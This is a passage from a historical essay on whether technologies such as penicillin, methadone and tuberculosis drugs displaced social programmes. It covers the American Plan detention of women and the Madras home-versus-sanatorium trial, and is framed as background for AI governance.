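# When technology replaced social programmes, when it did not, and what this suggests for AI governance

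## The idea that technology can replace social programmes

A *technological fix* is a technical means of reducing a social problem without first changing people's motives or habits. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) recounts an early example from Howard Scott, who led a movement of American "technocrats" that wanted engineers to run the country. In 1921, Scott told a newspaper about passengers who kept falling from the crowded running boards of streetcars. Laws, policing and public education had done little to prevent the falls. Engineers then built streetcars without outside platforms, so passengers could no longer ride on the outside.

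In this report, a *programme* is an organised public intervention that tries to solve a problem by directing behaviour, such as a law, an inspection system, a detention scheme or a treaty. The laws and policing in Scott's story are examples. A *coercive programme* works by compulsion, such as detention, forced treatment or penalties. *Displacement* happens when a programme ends or shrinks because a technology has done the programme's job. Drugs, vaccines and devices have displaced programmes several times. In other cases the programme continued alongside the technology, or officials closed it, relying on a technology that did not do the job.

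The difference bears on whether technical progress will make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) unnecessary. *Alignment* means methods for making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. *AI governance* means the laws, standards, audits, agreements and company rules that determine how people build and use AI.

### Weinberg's essay

The term "technological fix" comes from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who helped to design the first nuclear reactors and directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) argues that social problems exist because many individuals behave in ways that harm society, so solving one means persuading or forcing many people to behave differently, such as by having fewer babies or driving more carefully. Weinberg called the legal, moral and educational ways of doing this "social engineering". In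 his view, technical problems are simpler because far fewer people have to make decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison.

Technical problems also have clearer endings. Nobody can say exactly when a city has had enough renewal, whereas an H-bomb, as Weinberg put it in an earlier lecture on the same theme, "either goes off or it doesn't go off". (A clear answer need not be a cheap one. Another of Weinberg's examples was the nuclear-powered aeroplane, which cost about a billion dollars to prove not worth pursuing.)

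Weinberg's definition of a fix had two halves, and it is easy to run them together. A fix might eliminate a social problem without any change in attitudes, or it might alter the problem so that solving it became more feasible. Only a fix that eliminates the problem would let a government close a programme and walk away. Most of his examples are of the weaker sort:

- **The intra-uterine device (IUD).** The contraceptive pill asks a woman to stay motivated every day, and the IUD asks her once. Weinberg thought this the most important new fix and expected it to make India's population problem "much less hopeless", though within ten years the Indian government was sterilising people by force.
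- **The hydrogen bomb.** It made large-scale war too frightening to start, without making anyone more tolerant. Asked to choose between religious leaders and weapons technologists as peacemakers, Weinberg said he would vote for the technologists.
- **Nuclear desalination.** Instead of pressing Californians to use less water, engineers would make more of it from the sea. He expected huge plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and eventually water at under ten cents per thousand gallons.
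- **Safer cars.** Weinberg took this one from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who held that a safer car would cut deaths sooner and more surely than a campaign for careful driving.

He acknowledged that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable". In physics, a metastable state survives a small disturbance but collapses under a larger one. He considered peace under the H-bomb metastable because an aggressor still had a large advantage and the gap between rich and poor nations remained. To reduce the aggressor's advantage, he proposed another fix, civil defence. The United States never built it on the scale this required, and later put its hopes in missile defence. By the end of the essay he had conceded nearly all of his critics' points: fixes are temporary, they create new problems, and putting one into effect takes social action. "Technology will never replace social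 engineering," he concluded, but it gives the social engineer more options and, above all, more time.

Weinberg went further in private. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) quotes a 1965 letter in which he wondered whether technology would "make social science obsolete". After the Watts riots in Los Angeles that August, he urged officials to put air conditioners into some 150,000 slum dwellings, for about $40 million, because he thought heat helped cause riots. Even this proposal was partly meant to make riots less likely for long enough to let deeper social changes work.

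Some programmes, called *holding measures*, limit harm until a technology arrives. For example, a city might ban watering lawns while engineers finish a desalination plant. People who defend a holding measure are betting that the technology will arrive and solve the problem.

The desalination scheme shows how such a bet can fail. Weinberg developed it into a plan for whole "agro-industrial complexes" around giant reactors, which the Johnson administration did not pursue. Richard Meier, a chemist turned planner whose work had helped inspire it, objected that earlier complexes of this kind had been "dismal failures" because their designers neglected settlement, law, custom, education and management. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer, whom Johnston quotes, made a related criticism in 1975. They did not object to safer cars or the polio vaccine, because these served values most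 people already held, but they saw no reason to think poverty could be solved nearly as easily. Weinberg replied that social fixes also have side effects, and a worse record.

He may have been right about that, but his later proposals for nuclear power count against the simple version of his thesis. Cheap atomic energy was supposed to spare society the trouble of reorganising itself, yet he, its chief advocate, came to want a new and very demanding institution to look after it. He proposed putting reactors in large clusters far from cities, inside high-security "nuclear parks" under the care of a "nuclear priesthood" of specialists.

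A popular version of the thesis is *Society Is Fixed, Biology Is Mutable*, a 2014 post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander had heard a lecture that offered two possible reasons for the rise in attention deficit disorder, the spiritual emptiness of modern adolescence and a lack of iron in the diet. He hoped the cause was iron, because iron is easier to supply. His best example is leaded petrol. After some refineries changed their process and filling stations began selling unleaded petrol, crime fell by about half over a couple of decades, though researchers still dispute how much of that fall lead explains.

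Another problem with the lead example is that a ban removed the lead. The ban was a coercive programme, but it applied to a small number of refiners and did not try to change the motives of millions of drivers. Safer cars are similar, since manufacturers had to fit the equipment and governments eventually required much of it. Weinberg's argument from the number of decisions therefore supports a slightly different conclusion from the one he drew. Problems are easier to solve when few people have to change, and a law aimed at a few firms can meet that condition as well as a device can.

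One reader of Alexander's essay also commented that we rarely notice a problem has a technical solution until somebody finds it, whereas anyone can picture a social solution, however remote. Technical solutions then look easier than they are, because we overlook the ones that were never found. This seems to me a good reason to look at fixes that people had to judge before they knew how things would turn out.

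### Early tests: methadone, Antabuse, the breath analyser and gun control

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni had begun defending such fixes, which he called "shortcuts", in 1968. Newberry's *Technological Fix* recounts Etzioni's example of street lighting. Critics claimed that brighter streets treat a symptom and push crime round the corner. Etzioni answered that nobody knew where the criminals went, and that crime on the lit streets had at least fallen. Society was often choosing, he wrote, "between treatment of symptoms and no treatment at all". That is a fair reply to anyone holding out for a complete cure, but without knowing where the criminals went, nobody could tell whether total crime had fallen.

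In *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change*, Etzioni and Remp (1973) examined evaluations of four shortcuts: methadone for heroin addiction, Antabuse (a drug that makes people ill if they drink) for alcoholism, the breath analyser for road safety, and gun control for crime. They considered only measures that did not require very large new resources, psychotherapy, total planning or revolution. They suggested that technological handling of such problems may be the answer.

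The four relate to social programmes in different ways. A *substitute* is a technology that reduces the need for a programme, as the redesigned streetcar reduced the need for policing. A *complement* is a technology that works only with a programme, or makes the programme work better. The breath analyser is a complement because it prevents drunk driving only when a law sets a limit, police stop drivers and courts punish offenders. Gun control is itself a programme. Antabuse is closer to a substitute, but it works only if the drinker keeps taking it, which takes the daily motivation that Weinberg had hoped technology would make unnecessary.

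Half a century later, engineers can build the alcohol check into the car, which might one day replace much roadside policing. But *Drunken Driving Is a Persistent Problem*, by the physician and historian Lerner, explains that it still took an act of Congress to call for such devices in new American cars, and that the federal road safety agency first had to examine the available technologies and choose among them.

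Methadone, a long-acting synthetic opioid, received the closest scrutiny. A regular dose holds off withdrawal and craving for heroin. Vincent Dole and Marie Nyswander began their maintenance experiment in New York in 1964, hoping to reduce crime and return patients to ordinary life. In *Methadone Maintenance: A Technological Fix* (1973), Dorothy Nelkin took up Weinberg's question and mostly answered no. In passages that the history blog Points quotes in *Intolerable Normalcies*, she described heroin addiction as a response to "real and overwhelming social or psychological difficulties" that no simple fix could resolve, and found conflict at every level from national policy to individual clinics.

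Nelkin was right about the conflict. The Nixon administration expanded methadone treatment in the early 1970s, partly because soldiers were coming home from Vietnam addicted. It used free-standing clinics under special regulation, outside routine medical practice. Dole disliked this arrangement because he thought it gave federal officials unprecedented entry into medicine. But the drug itself did better than Nelkin's account might suggest. The Institute of Medicine's *Federal Regulation of Methadone Treatment* (1995) treated its effectiveness against opiate addiction as well established, while noting that long-term use remained limited and controversial. Methadone worked as a medicine, but it did not solve the social problem around it, and it brought a new programme of specially regulated clinics.

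### Three rules for technological fixes

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to say in advance which problems will yield to a fix. They published three rules in the journal *Nature* in 2008, and drew them from a contrast between vaccinating children, where research has brought great progress, and teaching them to read, where it has brought little. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, gives the wording, and ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* the reasoning:

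1. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution. A vaccine does most of the work itself, so it succeeds even within what the two called a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health system. A reading method has to work through a particular teacher, child and school.
2. People must be able to judge the effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their results are hard to argue with, and this lets doctors, parents, schools, insurers and regulators act together. No method of teaching reading has won lasting or widespread acceptance.
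3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. The first vaccine came from trial and folk wisdom over two centuries ago, and researchers have been improving on it ever since. Reading has no equivalent to improve.

When a problem fails these tests, Sarewitz and Nelson wanted governments to stop advertising research as a short- or medium-term solution, but not to stop the research itself.

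The rules explain methadone's troubles fairly well. The drug acts directly on withdrawal and craving, but not on whatever led a person to heroin. The people involved also never agreed on what counted as success. The founders of methadone treatment wanted patients to be stable and commit fewer crimes, while many others considered patients uncured until they took no drug at all, even if they held a job while on a daily dose.

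The rules have a weaker record as forecasts. Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and, Hill reports, concluded that research should prioritise capturing carbon dioxide from the air over low-emission energy. Since then, solar and wind power have become cheap and spread across the world, while air capture still removes a tiny share of emissions. Air capture fits the rules well because the machine itself produces the intended effect, removing carbon dioxide. But the rules don't account for cost or whether anyone has a reason to buy the machine.

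### How much harm a fix leaves

They also leave out how many people the technology reaches. A piece of arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows why this matters:

remaining harm = original harm × (1 − effectiveness × coverage)

Effectiveness is the share of harm that a fix prevents among the people it reaches, and coverage is the share of people it reaches. Suppose a fix is 95% effective and reaches 70% of people. It prevents 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of the harm and leaves 33.5%. Of those 33.5 percentage points, 30 are among people the fix didn't reach and 3.5 are among people it reached but didn't protect. Making the fix fully effective would therefore prevent another 3.5 points of harm. Raising coverage to 90% without improving the fix would prevent another 19, and raising coverage is usually the job of a social programme.

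People may also take more risks or neglect precautions when a technology makes a danger seem smaller, an effect called *rebound*. If everyone takes 20% more risk and harm rises in proportion, the remaining 33.5% becomes about 40%. If only the people with protection take more risk, the total rises only to 34.2%, so the main concern is unprotected people taking more risk. Mark Kleiman made the general point in *Drugs and Drug Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, where he wrote that lowering the risk of each use of a drug may increase the total damage if more people use it or users take more. How likely that is depends heavily on how effective the fix is. In the example above, risk-taking would have to nearly triple to cancel the whole benefit. With a fix only 30% effective at the same coverage, a rise of 27% would be enough.

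The formula assumes that harm adds up person by person, which is often wrong. With a contagious disease, it can underestimate the benefit of a technology, because each protected person also shields others. It can overestimate the benefit in a *weakest-link problem*, where the result for everyone depends on the least protected participant, as a sea wall holds back the tide only as well as its lowest stretch. Average coverage is then almost useless as a measure of safety. Effectiveness can also decay when the technology meets an *adaptive opponent*, meaning a microbe, insect, state or other agent that changes in response to the technology. Etzioni's burglars were adaptive opponents if they did move to the darker streets.

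All this makes it risky to infer from a good technology that a programme became unnecessary, or from the end of a programme that the technology worked. Four questions help to keep the two apart in any particular case:

- **Did the programme end?** A law can stay on the books long after officials stop using it, and a programme can shrink without closing.
- **Did the technology cause the ending?** Budgets, court rulings and changes of opinion also close programmes, sometimes in the same years in which a new drug or device appears.
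- **What public machinery did the technology itself need?** Methadone needed clinics and regulators, and the breath analyser needed police and courts.
- **Did the problem or the compulsion return?** A fix that is metastable in Weinberg's sense can look like a complete success for decades.

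## Penicillin and the detention of women for venereal disease

Penicillin comes close to an ideal technological fix. A short course cures early syphilis without requiring patients to change their habits, a blood test can confirm the result, and the bacterium has not become resistant in more than eighty years. In 1943, when doctors first found that penicillin worked against syphilis, officials across the United States were arresting women on suspicion of venereal disease and locking up those who tested positive. If a drug can end a coercive programme by itself, penicillin should have ended this one.

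Officials called the programme the American Plan. *The Long American Plan* (Stern, 2015) uses court cases and government archives to trace it into the 1970s, although most historians treat it as an episode of the First World War.

### How the American Plan worked

The Plan grew out of fear for soldiers' health. In 1917 the War Department created a Commission on Training Camp Activities, which organised films and baseball for recruits. It also sent agents to clear infected women from "moral zones" that reached five miles around each camp. By mid-1918 army doctors had found that most infected soldiers caught their disease before they enlisted. Officials took this as a reason to police everywhere, though it might have counted against policing the streets around camps. Federal agencies pressed the states to pass a ready-made law, and thirty-nine had done so by the end of the war.

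The law set up a procedure with three steps:

1. Health officers could order the arrest and examination of anyone they "reasonably suspected" of carrying a venereal disease. In twenty-seven states prostitutes and their customers fell under suspicion automatically. Elsewhere a reputation for promiscuity or "suspicious conduct" could be enough.
2. A doctor, usually a man, inspected the woman's genitals and often took blood. In Seattle, detainees could not post bail or get a hearing until they had submitted to this.
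3. If the test was positive, the woman went to a jail, hospital, reformatory or converted brothel until officials judged her non-infectious. Her detention had no fixed length.

Congress paid for part of this through the Chamberlain–Kahn Act of July 1918. The Act provided $1 million to help states detain and treat civilians who might infect the armed forces, and created an Interdepartmental Social Hygiene Board to distribute the money.

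Historians usually estimate that 18,000 women entered federally supported institutions between 1918 and 1920. Another estimate is that agents and police apprehended 30,000 women and girls during the rest of the war and the demobilisation. Stern thinks these numbers are a small fraction of the true total. The first estimate leaves out jails and hospitals that took no federal money, and neither covers the decades of detention that followed. His case for a much higher total is persuasive, though his most exact figure is "tens of thousands".

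Most of the laws applied to both sexes on paper, but of the 1,782 people New York courts sent to institutions for "chastity offenses" during the 1920s, only 67 were men. Stern concludes that the Plan policed women's sexual conduct more than it policed disease. It could hardly have controlled disease well, since it left nearly all infected civilian men at large. The Plan therefore served both to control disease and to police women's conduct, and a cure could serve only the first purpose.

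### From months of confinement to weeks

The law required a woman to stay until she was cured or non-infectious, but doctors had no reliable way to achieve either. For syphilis they used Salvarsan, an arsenic compound introduced in 1910 that worked moderately well but required painful injections over a long period. Many also used mercury, which was poisonous and did little good. Stern cites a physician's view that mercury and arsenic together may have killed as many patients as syphilis did. For gonorrhoea, which was more common, doctors had no effective treatment.

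Taken literally, the rule could have kept some women locked up indefinitely. In practice, officials gave up and released them after some months, or occasionally years, sometimes with orders to continue treatment outside. Many women did not wait to be released. Inmates escaped from one house in Jacksonville, Florida, eighty times in two years. Fires destroyed five of the forty-three federally funded institutions, and inmates almost certainly started some of them.

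The Plan first shrank when no cure was in sight. After the war Congress stopped funding the Social Hygiene Board, which closed by 1923. The federal venereal disease division inherited the Board's work, but the division's budget fell from $4 million in 1920 to under $60,000 in 1926. Detention became less common but continued under state law. In December 1925 an assistant surgeon general wrote to every state health department, and nearly all replied that they still enforced their version of the model law.

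Federal agents returned in 1941, when the government set up a Social Protection Division under Eliot Ness, a former Prohibition agent. Police again arrested thousands of women. In Leesville, Louisiana, they arrested a waitress, apparently because she was dining alone, and kept her in jail for seven days until she agreed to enter an isolation hospital, where she tested negative.

As the jails filled, the Public Health Service opened *rapid treatment centres*, twenty by the end of 1943 and forty-seven by 1947. Doctors there treated gonorrhoea with sulfa drugs, which had become its first effective treatment in the late 1930s. They treated syphilis with arsenic and bismuth at first, and with penicillin as supplies grew. Some patients stayed four to eight weeks for observation, and the Service set a limit of ten weeks. Stern calls this shorter confinement the largest wartime change to the Plan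 and credits better treatment for it.

Penicillin was only part of the reason treatment became faster. Walter Clarke of the American Social Hygiene Association, a private group that had helped write the model laws, praised the new centres in 1943. He thought they could cure perhaps 80% of gonorrhoea and early syphilis cases, some in as little as fifteen days. Penicillin was still scarce that year, so much of the time saved early on probably came from sulfa drugs and faster use of the older treatments.

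Better drugs also made detention more useful to officials. A bed can hold about four women a year if each stays ninety days, and about twenty-four if each stays fifteen. Officials could say for the first time, with some truth, that they were curing the women they locked up. During the war, then, the new drugs complemented the coercive programme. Several centres still had locked gates and barbed wire, and the head of the federal venereal disease division worried about their "prostitute prison camp aspect". Some local jails held women until there were enough to fill a vehicle.

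### Did penicillin end the detentions?

Federal involvement appears to have ended with the war, although many treatment centres stayed open for a time. Local authorities continued to detain women after the war and after penicillin became plentiful. In May 1947 police in Wichita, Kansas, arrested two sisters, Fern and Pauline Welch, and the city kept them in jail for weeks because they refused an examination. The Kansas Supreme Court sided with the city.

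The last legal challenge that Stern found is *Reynolds v. McNichols*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1973, thirty years after penicillin was shown to work against syphilis. Police in Denver had arrested Roxanne Reynolds, a prostitute, in 1970, and repeatedly ordered her over the next year and a half to report for examination and treatment. She complied three times and then refused. When police arrested her again, they let her choose between forty-eight hours in jail, with an examination, and an immediate injection of penicillin that would make her eligible for release. She took the injection and later sued. The court remarked that "prostitution and venereal disease are no strangers" and upheld the city's ordinance.

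So penicillin may have helped to end the Plan, though not quickly. Two other causes contributed in the same years.

The end of wartime demand explains the federal withdrawal well. The federal government withdrew after both world wars, though a cure existed only by the end of the second. But peace cannot explain the end of local detention, which had continued after the First World War.

Defendants' rights grew in the same period. In 1950 an Oklahoma court freed a couple whom officials had held for two days after both tested negative, and called the confinement "a subterfuge" for punishing an affair. In 1952 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man whom officials had physically forced to undergo an examination for drugs. The Court guaranteed poor defendants a lawyer in 1963 and set out the rights of people in police custody in 1966. The *Reynolds* court ruled after all these Supreme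 Court decisions and still upheld detention. Campaigners had more success in San Francisco, where the sex workers' organisation COYOTE, founded in 1973, opposed compulsory examination and a three-day quarantine for people arrested for prostitution. A judge suspended the practice for a time because the city enforced it selectively.

Stern thinks courts probably became readier to protect the accused partly because venereal disease had become treatable. His best example is a 1944 case from Washington, D.C., in which the court said that gonorrhoea, unlike smallpox, was not an immediate threat to the public. But the court's stated reason was that gonorrhoea spreads only under limited circumstances, which was also true before it became treatable. A California court had dismissed much the same argument in 1919, so something had changed, but the 1944 opinion does not prove that treatment was the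 cause.

Nobody can say precisely how much each cause contributed to the decline in detentions, because there is no yearly count to compare with the supply of penicillin. Court cases are a poor substitute. Appeals courts heard only twelve challenges between 1942 and 1945, when thousands of women were in detention, so local detention in the 1950s could have been much more common than the few cases from that decade suggest. The evidence best fits the view that drugs ended long confinement, the end of the war ended most of the federal programme, and changes in law, politics and attitudes ended most of what remained. Penicillin made those later changes easier, because it is hard to justify locking someone up for months over an infection that a clinic can cure with an injection.

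Moral concerns probably slowed the process. *Sex, Sin, and Science* (Peterman, 2009), a review of John Parascandola's history of syphilis, reports that some people feared penicillin would give "complete freedom to indulge in licentiousness". Parascandola argued that social hygienists cared at least as much about morals as about health, and so would not stop when the disease was beaten.

The legal powers remained after penicillin came into use. Syphilis and gonorrhoea stayed on the federal list of diseases that could warrant quarantine until 1983. In 2015, every state still had a law that let officials decide which infections justify isolation, including tuberculosis and newer diseases. Washington State's current statute is an amended version of its 1919 law, though it now forbids the use of jails and makes restrictive orders a last resort. Courts also examine quarantine much more strictly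 than they once did. Penicillin had removed one reason to use these powers, but HIV, which had no effective treatment when it appeared in the 1980s, gave states another. They used revised American Plan laws to require tests of people under arrest for certain crimes, and officials cited the old cases. A few places isolated people with HIV.

### What happened to syphilis

Penicillin did much more to reduce syphilis than to end the detentions. According to *Penicillin and the Sexual Revolution* (Francis, 2013), the incidence of syphilis in the United States fell by 95% between 1947 and 1957, and deaths fell by 75%. Deaths probably fell less because syphilis can take many years to kill, so people infected before the cure went on dying after it. Clark, in an Emory University account of the research, puts the peak at 20,000 deaths in 1939, so deaths had begun to fall before doctors had penicillin.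 According to the medical review *Congenital Syphilis*, the rate of congenital syphilis, which a baby catches from its mother before or during birth, eventually fell from 368 to 37 cases per 100,000.

Other populations had very different experiences. *The Global Epidemiology of Syphilis in the Past Century* (Kenyon, Osbak and Tsoumanis, 2016) compares the share of pregnant women with syphilis. This share is a better measure than reported cases, because antenatal clinics test women who have no symptoms, while case reports depend on who seeks care and which doctors file the forms. The paper's search found thirteen populations, in eleven countries, with figures from both before 1952 and later, and the paper adjusts these figures for the kind of blood test used.

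| Population | Share of pregnant women with syphilis |
|---|---|
| Canada, Denmark, Finland, Norway, white Americans | Under 1% before 1945 |
| United Kingdom | 0.4% by 1947 |
| Japan, Singapore | Under 2% by 1955 |
| India | 1.6% in 1973, 0.1% in 1982 |
| White South Africans | Under 1% by 1991 |
| Black Americans (later figures from national health surveys) | 3.4% in 1978, 4.2% in 2001 |
| Zimbabwe, black South Africans | About 6% until the late 1990s, then just above 1% |

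Several populations had reached low levels of syphilis before penicillin was widely available, while others still had much higher levels fifty years later. Earlier access to Salvarsan may explain some of the early declines. Syphilis fell late in southern Africa, partly because treatment based on symptoms became more widely used, and partly because deaths from AIDS broke up the sexual networks through which syphilis spread.

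Kenyon and colleagues tested whether poor access to treatment explained the high plateaus. They compared national figures for syphilis prevalence in the 1990s and in 2008 with income per head, health spending, male circumcision and, for 2008, the screening and treatment of pregnant women. When they considered these factors together, only location in sub-Saharan Africa was associated with higher prevalence. Countries with much syphilis also tended to have much genital herpes, which antibiotics do not cure, so a shared cause seemed more likely to lie in how people's sexual relationships connect than in how well clinics treat infections.

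This is a hypothesis, and Kenyon and colleagues acknowledge that other studies contest it. Their regressions used fewer than ninety countries and crude measures of treatment, so they could easily have missed a real effect of treatment. Some of the early data are also weak. The pre-war American figures come from Baltimore, where 47% of white women had no syphilis test on record in 1937–38, against 8% of black women. The calculation counted only positive tests as cases but divided by all pregnant women, so it could have understated the white rate by nearly half. But errors of this size are far too small to explain the gap between the plateau in southern Africa and the low levels in Scandinavia. Penicillin lowered syphilis almost everywhere, but the size of the fall also depended on many other factors.

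### Did the cure encourage risk?

The economist Andrew Francis proposed that penicillin also changed behaviour. Applying the law of demand, he reasoned that syphilis had been part of the "cost" of sex outside marriage, and that people had more such sex once penicillin lowered that cost. If he is right, this was a case of rebound.

National statistics on sexual behaviour hardly existed for the period, so Francis used three indirect measures from the 1930s to the 1970s: the gonorrhoea rate, the ratio of births outside marriage, and the share of births to teenagers. He compared them across states according to how long ago syphilis had collapsed in each. Risky behaviour began to rise in the mid to late 1950s, as syphilis reached its low point and several years before the contraceptive pill, approved in 1960, could have had much effect. *Did antibiotics spur the sexual revolution?* (2013), a news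 report on the research, gives the increases from 1957 to 1975 as about 300% for gonorrhoea, over 200% for births outside marriage and nearly 50% for teenage births. It also reports that births to white teenagers, unlike the other measures, did not move inversely with syphilis deaths.

The timing counts against the pill as the original cause. It is weaker evidence for penicillin as the cause because, as Francis accepts, much else changed in the 1950s. The measures of sexual behaviour are also indirect. Births outside marriage depend on contraception, abortion and whether pregnant couples marry, as well as on how much sex people have. Gonorrhoea is a closer measure, but penicillin treated it too, so its rate reflects medical care as well as conduct. *Was the “sexual revolution” triggered by the decline of syphilis?*, a critical summary in BMJ, points out that gonorrhoea went on falling from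 its wartime peak in the years just after syphilis collapsed. It also concedes that rival explanations fit the dates poorly, since surveys of permissive values and religious observance show no sudden change at the right moment.

HIV is a more recent comparison. Effective drug combinations arrived in the 1990s, and researchers in Amsterdam, London and Montreal then found more risk-taking among men who have sex with men. The Amsterdam team thought the drugs had contributed, while the others leaned towards different explanations. There is now a similar argument about *pre-exposure prophylaxis*, a drug that prevents HIV infection. *Syphilis ascendant* (Willeford and Bachmann, 2016) cites research in which men taking it were up to 44.6 times as likely to contract syphilis as men who were not. That comparison is weak evidence of rebound, since men who expect to take more risks have more reason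 to ask for the drug.

Even if Francis is right, rebound came nowhere near cancelling the benefit against syphilis. If harm rises in proportion to risk-taking, people would have had to take twenty times as much risk to undo a 95% fall. But riskier behaviour still exposed people to other infections, and he argued that the collapse of syphilis in the 1950s helped HIV to spread in the 1980s. This is plausible, though three decades of other social change separate the two events.

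### The return of congenital syphilis

Success also made public syphilis control look unnecessary. In 1953, Peterman notes, the Eisenhower administration proposed to abolish the federal venereal disease programme because its job was essentially done. Syphilis later returned in waves. In 2000 and 2001, doctors reported 2.1 cases of its most infectious stages per 100,000 Americans a year, the lowest rate since 1941. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were by then trying to eliminate the disease, but the rate climbed to 6.3 by 2014 and 17.7 by 2022.

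Cuts to the elimination effort are probably not the whole explanation for the resurgence of syphilis. The extra funding ran from 2000 to 2005, and cases were already rising in the early to middle 2000s. The CDC suspended the effort in December 2013 because cases had risen so sharply. *Unraveling the resurgence of syphilis* (Fatima, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports that places with more elimination money had lower rates in later years, but notes that this correlation does not prove cause. Dating apps, drug use and the disruption of clinics during the Covid-19 pandemic probably contributed too. Penicillin still works, so failure of the drug does not explain the rise.

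The case for public services is strongest for newborns. The CDC (2025) provisionally counted nearly 4,000 cases of congenital syphilis in 2024, up almost 700% from 495 in 2015. Of the 3,755 cases in 2022, 282 ended in stillbirth or infant death. Cases rose only 2% from 2023 to 2024, but this was the twelfth annual increase in a row. Infectious syphilis in adults, meanwhile, fell nearly 22% in 2024, its second annual decline. As of September 2026, these were the latest national figures.

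Adult and newborn syphilis cases can move in opposite directions because a woman infected more than a year earlier usually no longer infects her sexual partners but can still infect a child during pregnancy. A fall in new adult infections therefore takes time to reduce newborn cases, unless women infected earlier are tested and treated.

Too often, pregnant women with syphilis go without testing or treatment. CIDRAP's *HHS announces expansion of prenatal syphilis testing*, a report from a news service at the University of Minnesota, states that 40% of women who deliver babies with congenital syphilis had no test during pregnancy. Willeford and Bachmann describe an earlier group of 458 mothers of infected babies, of whom 100 had no prenatal care and another 62 tested positive but received no treatment. In the formula for remaining harm, effectiveness is already very high, but coverage is too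 low.

Local health departments do much of the work of finding these women and their partners. Lori Tremmel Freeman, who leads the departments' national association, argued in CIDRAP's *CDC data show declines in sexually transmitted infections, rise in newborn syphilis* (2025) that the decline among adults could not have happened without the departments' staff, whose numbers have fallen because of budget cuts. Her members have an interest in this claim, but the pattern of missed tests and untreated mothers supports it.

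Responding to syphilis today does not require a return to the American Plan. In August 2026 the federal government committed $4 million to rapid syphilis testing in pregnancy (ASHA, *Federal Government Invests $4 Million to Prevent Syphilis in Newborns*, 2026). ASHA, then under another name, helped to write the detention laws of 1918. In Alaska, where syphilis has risen quickly since 2017, prisons and jails now test inmates unless they decline. *Opt-out screening boosts syphilis detection in correctional facilities* (Stulpin, 2026) reports that this has found cases that staff would probably have missed.

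## Drugs for tuberculosis and leprosy, and the end of compulsory isolation

Tuberculosis, a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs and spreads through the air, takes much longer to cure than early syphilis. Standard treatment lasts at least six months (Metcalfe, O'Donnell and Bangsberg, 2015, *Moving Beyond Directly Observed Therapy for Tuberculosis*), and many patients feel well long before it ends. Drugs helped empty the sanatoriums within about twenty years. New York City later began locking people up again because some patients stopped taking the drugs too soon.

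### What the sanatorium was for

Europe's first tuberculosis sanatorium opened in 1854, when doctors still blamed the disease on heredity or bad air. Karakousis and Mooney (2025) explain in *Respiratory Isolation for Tuberculosis* that it was a place of healing, where doctors did not routinely isolate patients. Patients went for the climate, exercise and food. Separation from other people was a side effect, and became a purpose only after scientists had found the bacterium and worked out how it spread. By the early 1950s the United States had more than 800 sanatoriums. Shah, Dansky and colleagues (2024) judge in *National Tuberculosis Coalition of America Guidelines for Respiratory Isolation and Restrictions* that it remains unclear whether sanatoriums reduced illness or deaths.

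A sanatorium of the 1940s offered rest, food, supervision and separation. Doctors cared most about rest, because tuberculosis sometimes heals by itself and they believed that months in bed helped. Some also collapsed the diseased lung to rest it further. *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* (2015), a history of treatment in Britain, describes two specialists who in 1945 rejected large studies showing no benefit from this procedure, because the results conflicted too much with clinical experience. The case for a special diet was even weaker, since nobody had shown that one worked better than ordinary nutritious food. Supervision included teaching patients how to live at home without infecting their families.

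The first effective drug did little to displace this system. An American team extracted streptomycin from a soil microbe in 1943, and in 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council began comparing streptomycin plus bed rest with bed rest alone. After six months the drug had slowed the disease without curing anyone, and the bacteria were becoming resistant to it. Some patients treated with bed rest alone had improved impressively. British doctors reasonably treated streptomycin as an addition to bed rest.

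Combining drugs made resistance much less likely to defeat treatment. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one bacterium in a million happens to resist drug A and one in a million resists drug B. A lung holding a hundred million bacteria then contains about a hundred that survive drug A, and their descendants soon make the drug useless. If the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one bacterium in a trillion resists both drugs, so the lung has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing even one.

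Combining drugs made a large difference in practice. *Realistic Chemotherapeutic Policies for Tuberculosis in India* (Menon, 1966) describes a trial of isoniazid, the best of the early drugs, with and without a second drug, PAS. After a year, 91% of patients on both drugs had consistently clear sputum cultures, compared with 44% to 73% of patients on various doses of isoniazid alone.

A drug combination that strong could in principle replace most of what sanatoriums did. It killed the bacteria that rest and food were supposed to help the body contain, and once treatment had stopped patients from spreading the bacteria, there was little reason to isolate them. It could not replace supervision, because somebody still had to make sure that patients took the pills.

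### The Madras trial

Menon directed the Tuberculosis Chemotherapy Centre in Madras, now Chennai, which Indian and British research councils ran with the Madras government and the World Health Organization. From 1956 the Centre tested whether patients on combined drugs needed to stay in a sanatorium. Its staff randomly assigned 193 newly diagnosed patients, 96 to treatment at home and 97 to a sanatorium. Doctors prescribed isoniazid plus PAS for all of them for one year.

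The sanatorium patients also had rest, nursing, an adequate diet and staff who supervised their medicine. The home patients came mostly from the poorest parts of the city. They lived in crowded housing, ate little and often did hard physical work for long hours. If the traditional treatment had added much to the effect of the drugs, the sanatorium patients should have done clearly better.

In *A 5-Year Study of Patients with Pulmonary Tuberculosis in a Concurrent Comparison*, Dawson, Devadatta and colleagues (1966) called the disease quiescent when a patient's cultures stayed negative over the last months of a period, though at five years they allowed one isolated positive culture.

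| Outcome | Home | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent after one year | 60 of 82 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Relapsed during the next four years | 4 of 57 (7%) | 7 of 69 (10%) |
| Quiescent at five years | 82 of 91 (90%) | 84 of 94 (89%) |
| Died of tuberculosis within five years | 5 of 91 (5%) | 6 of 94 (6%) |

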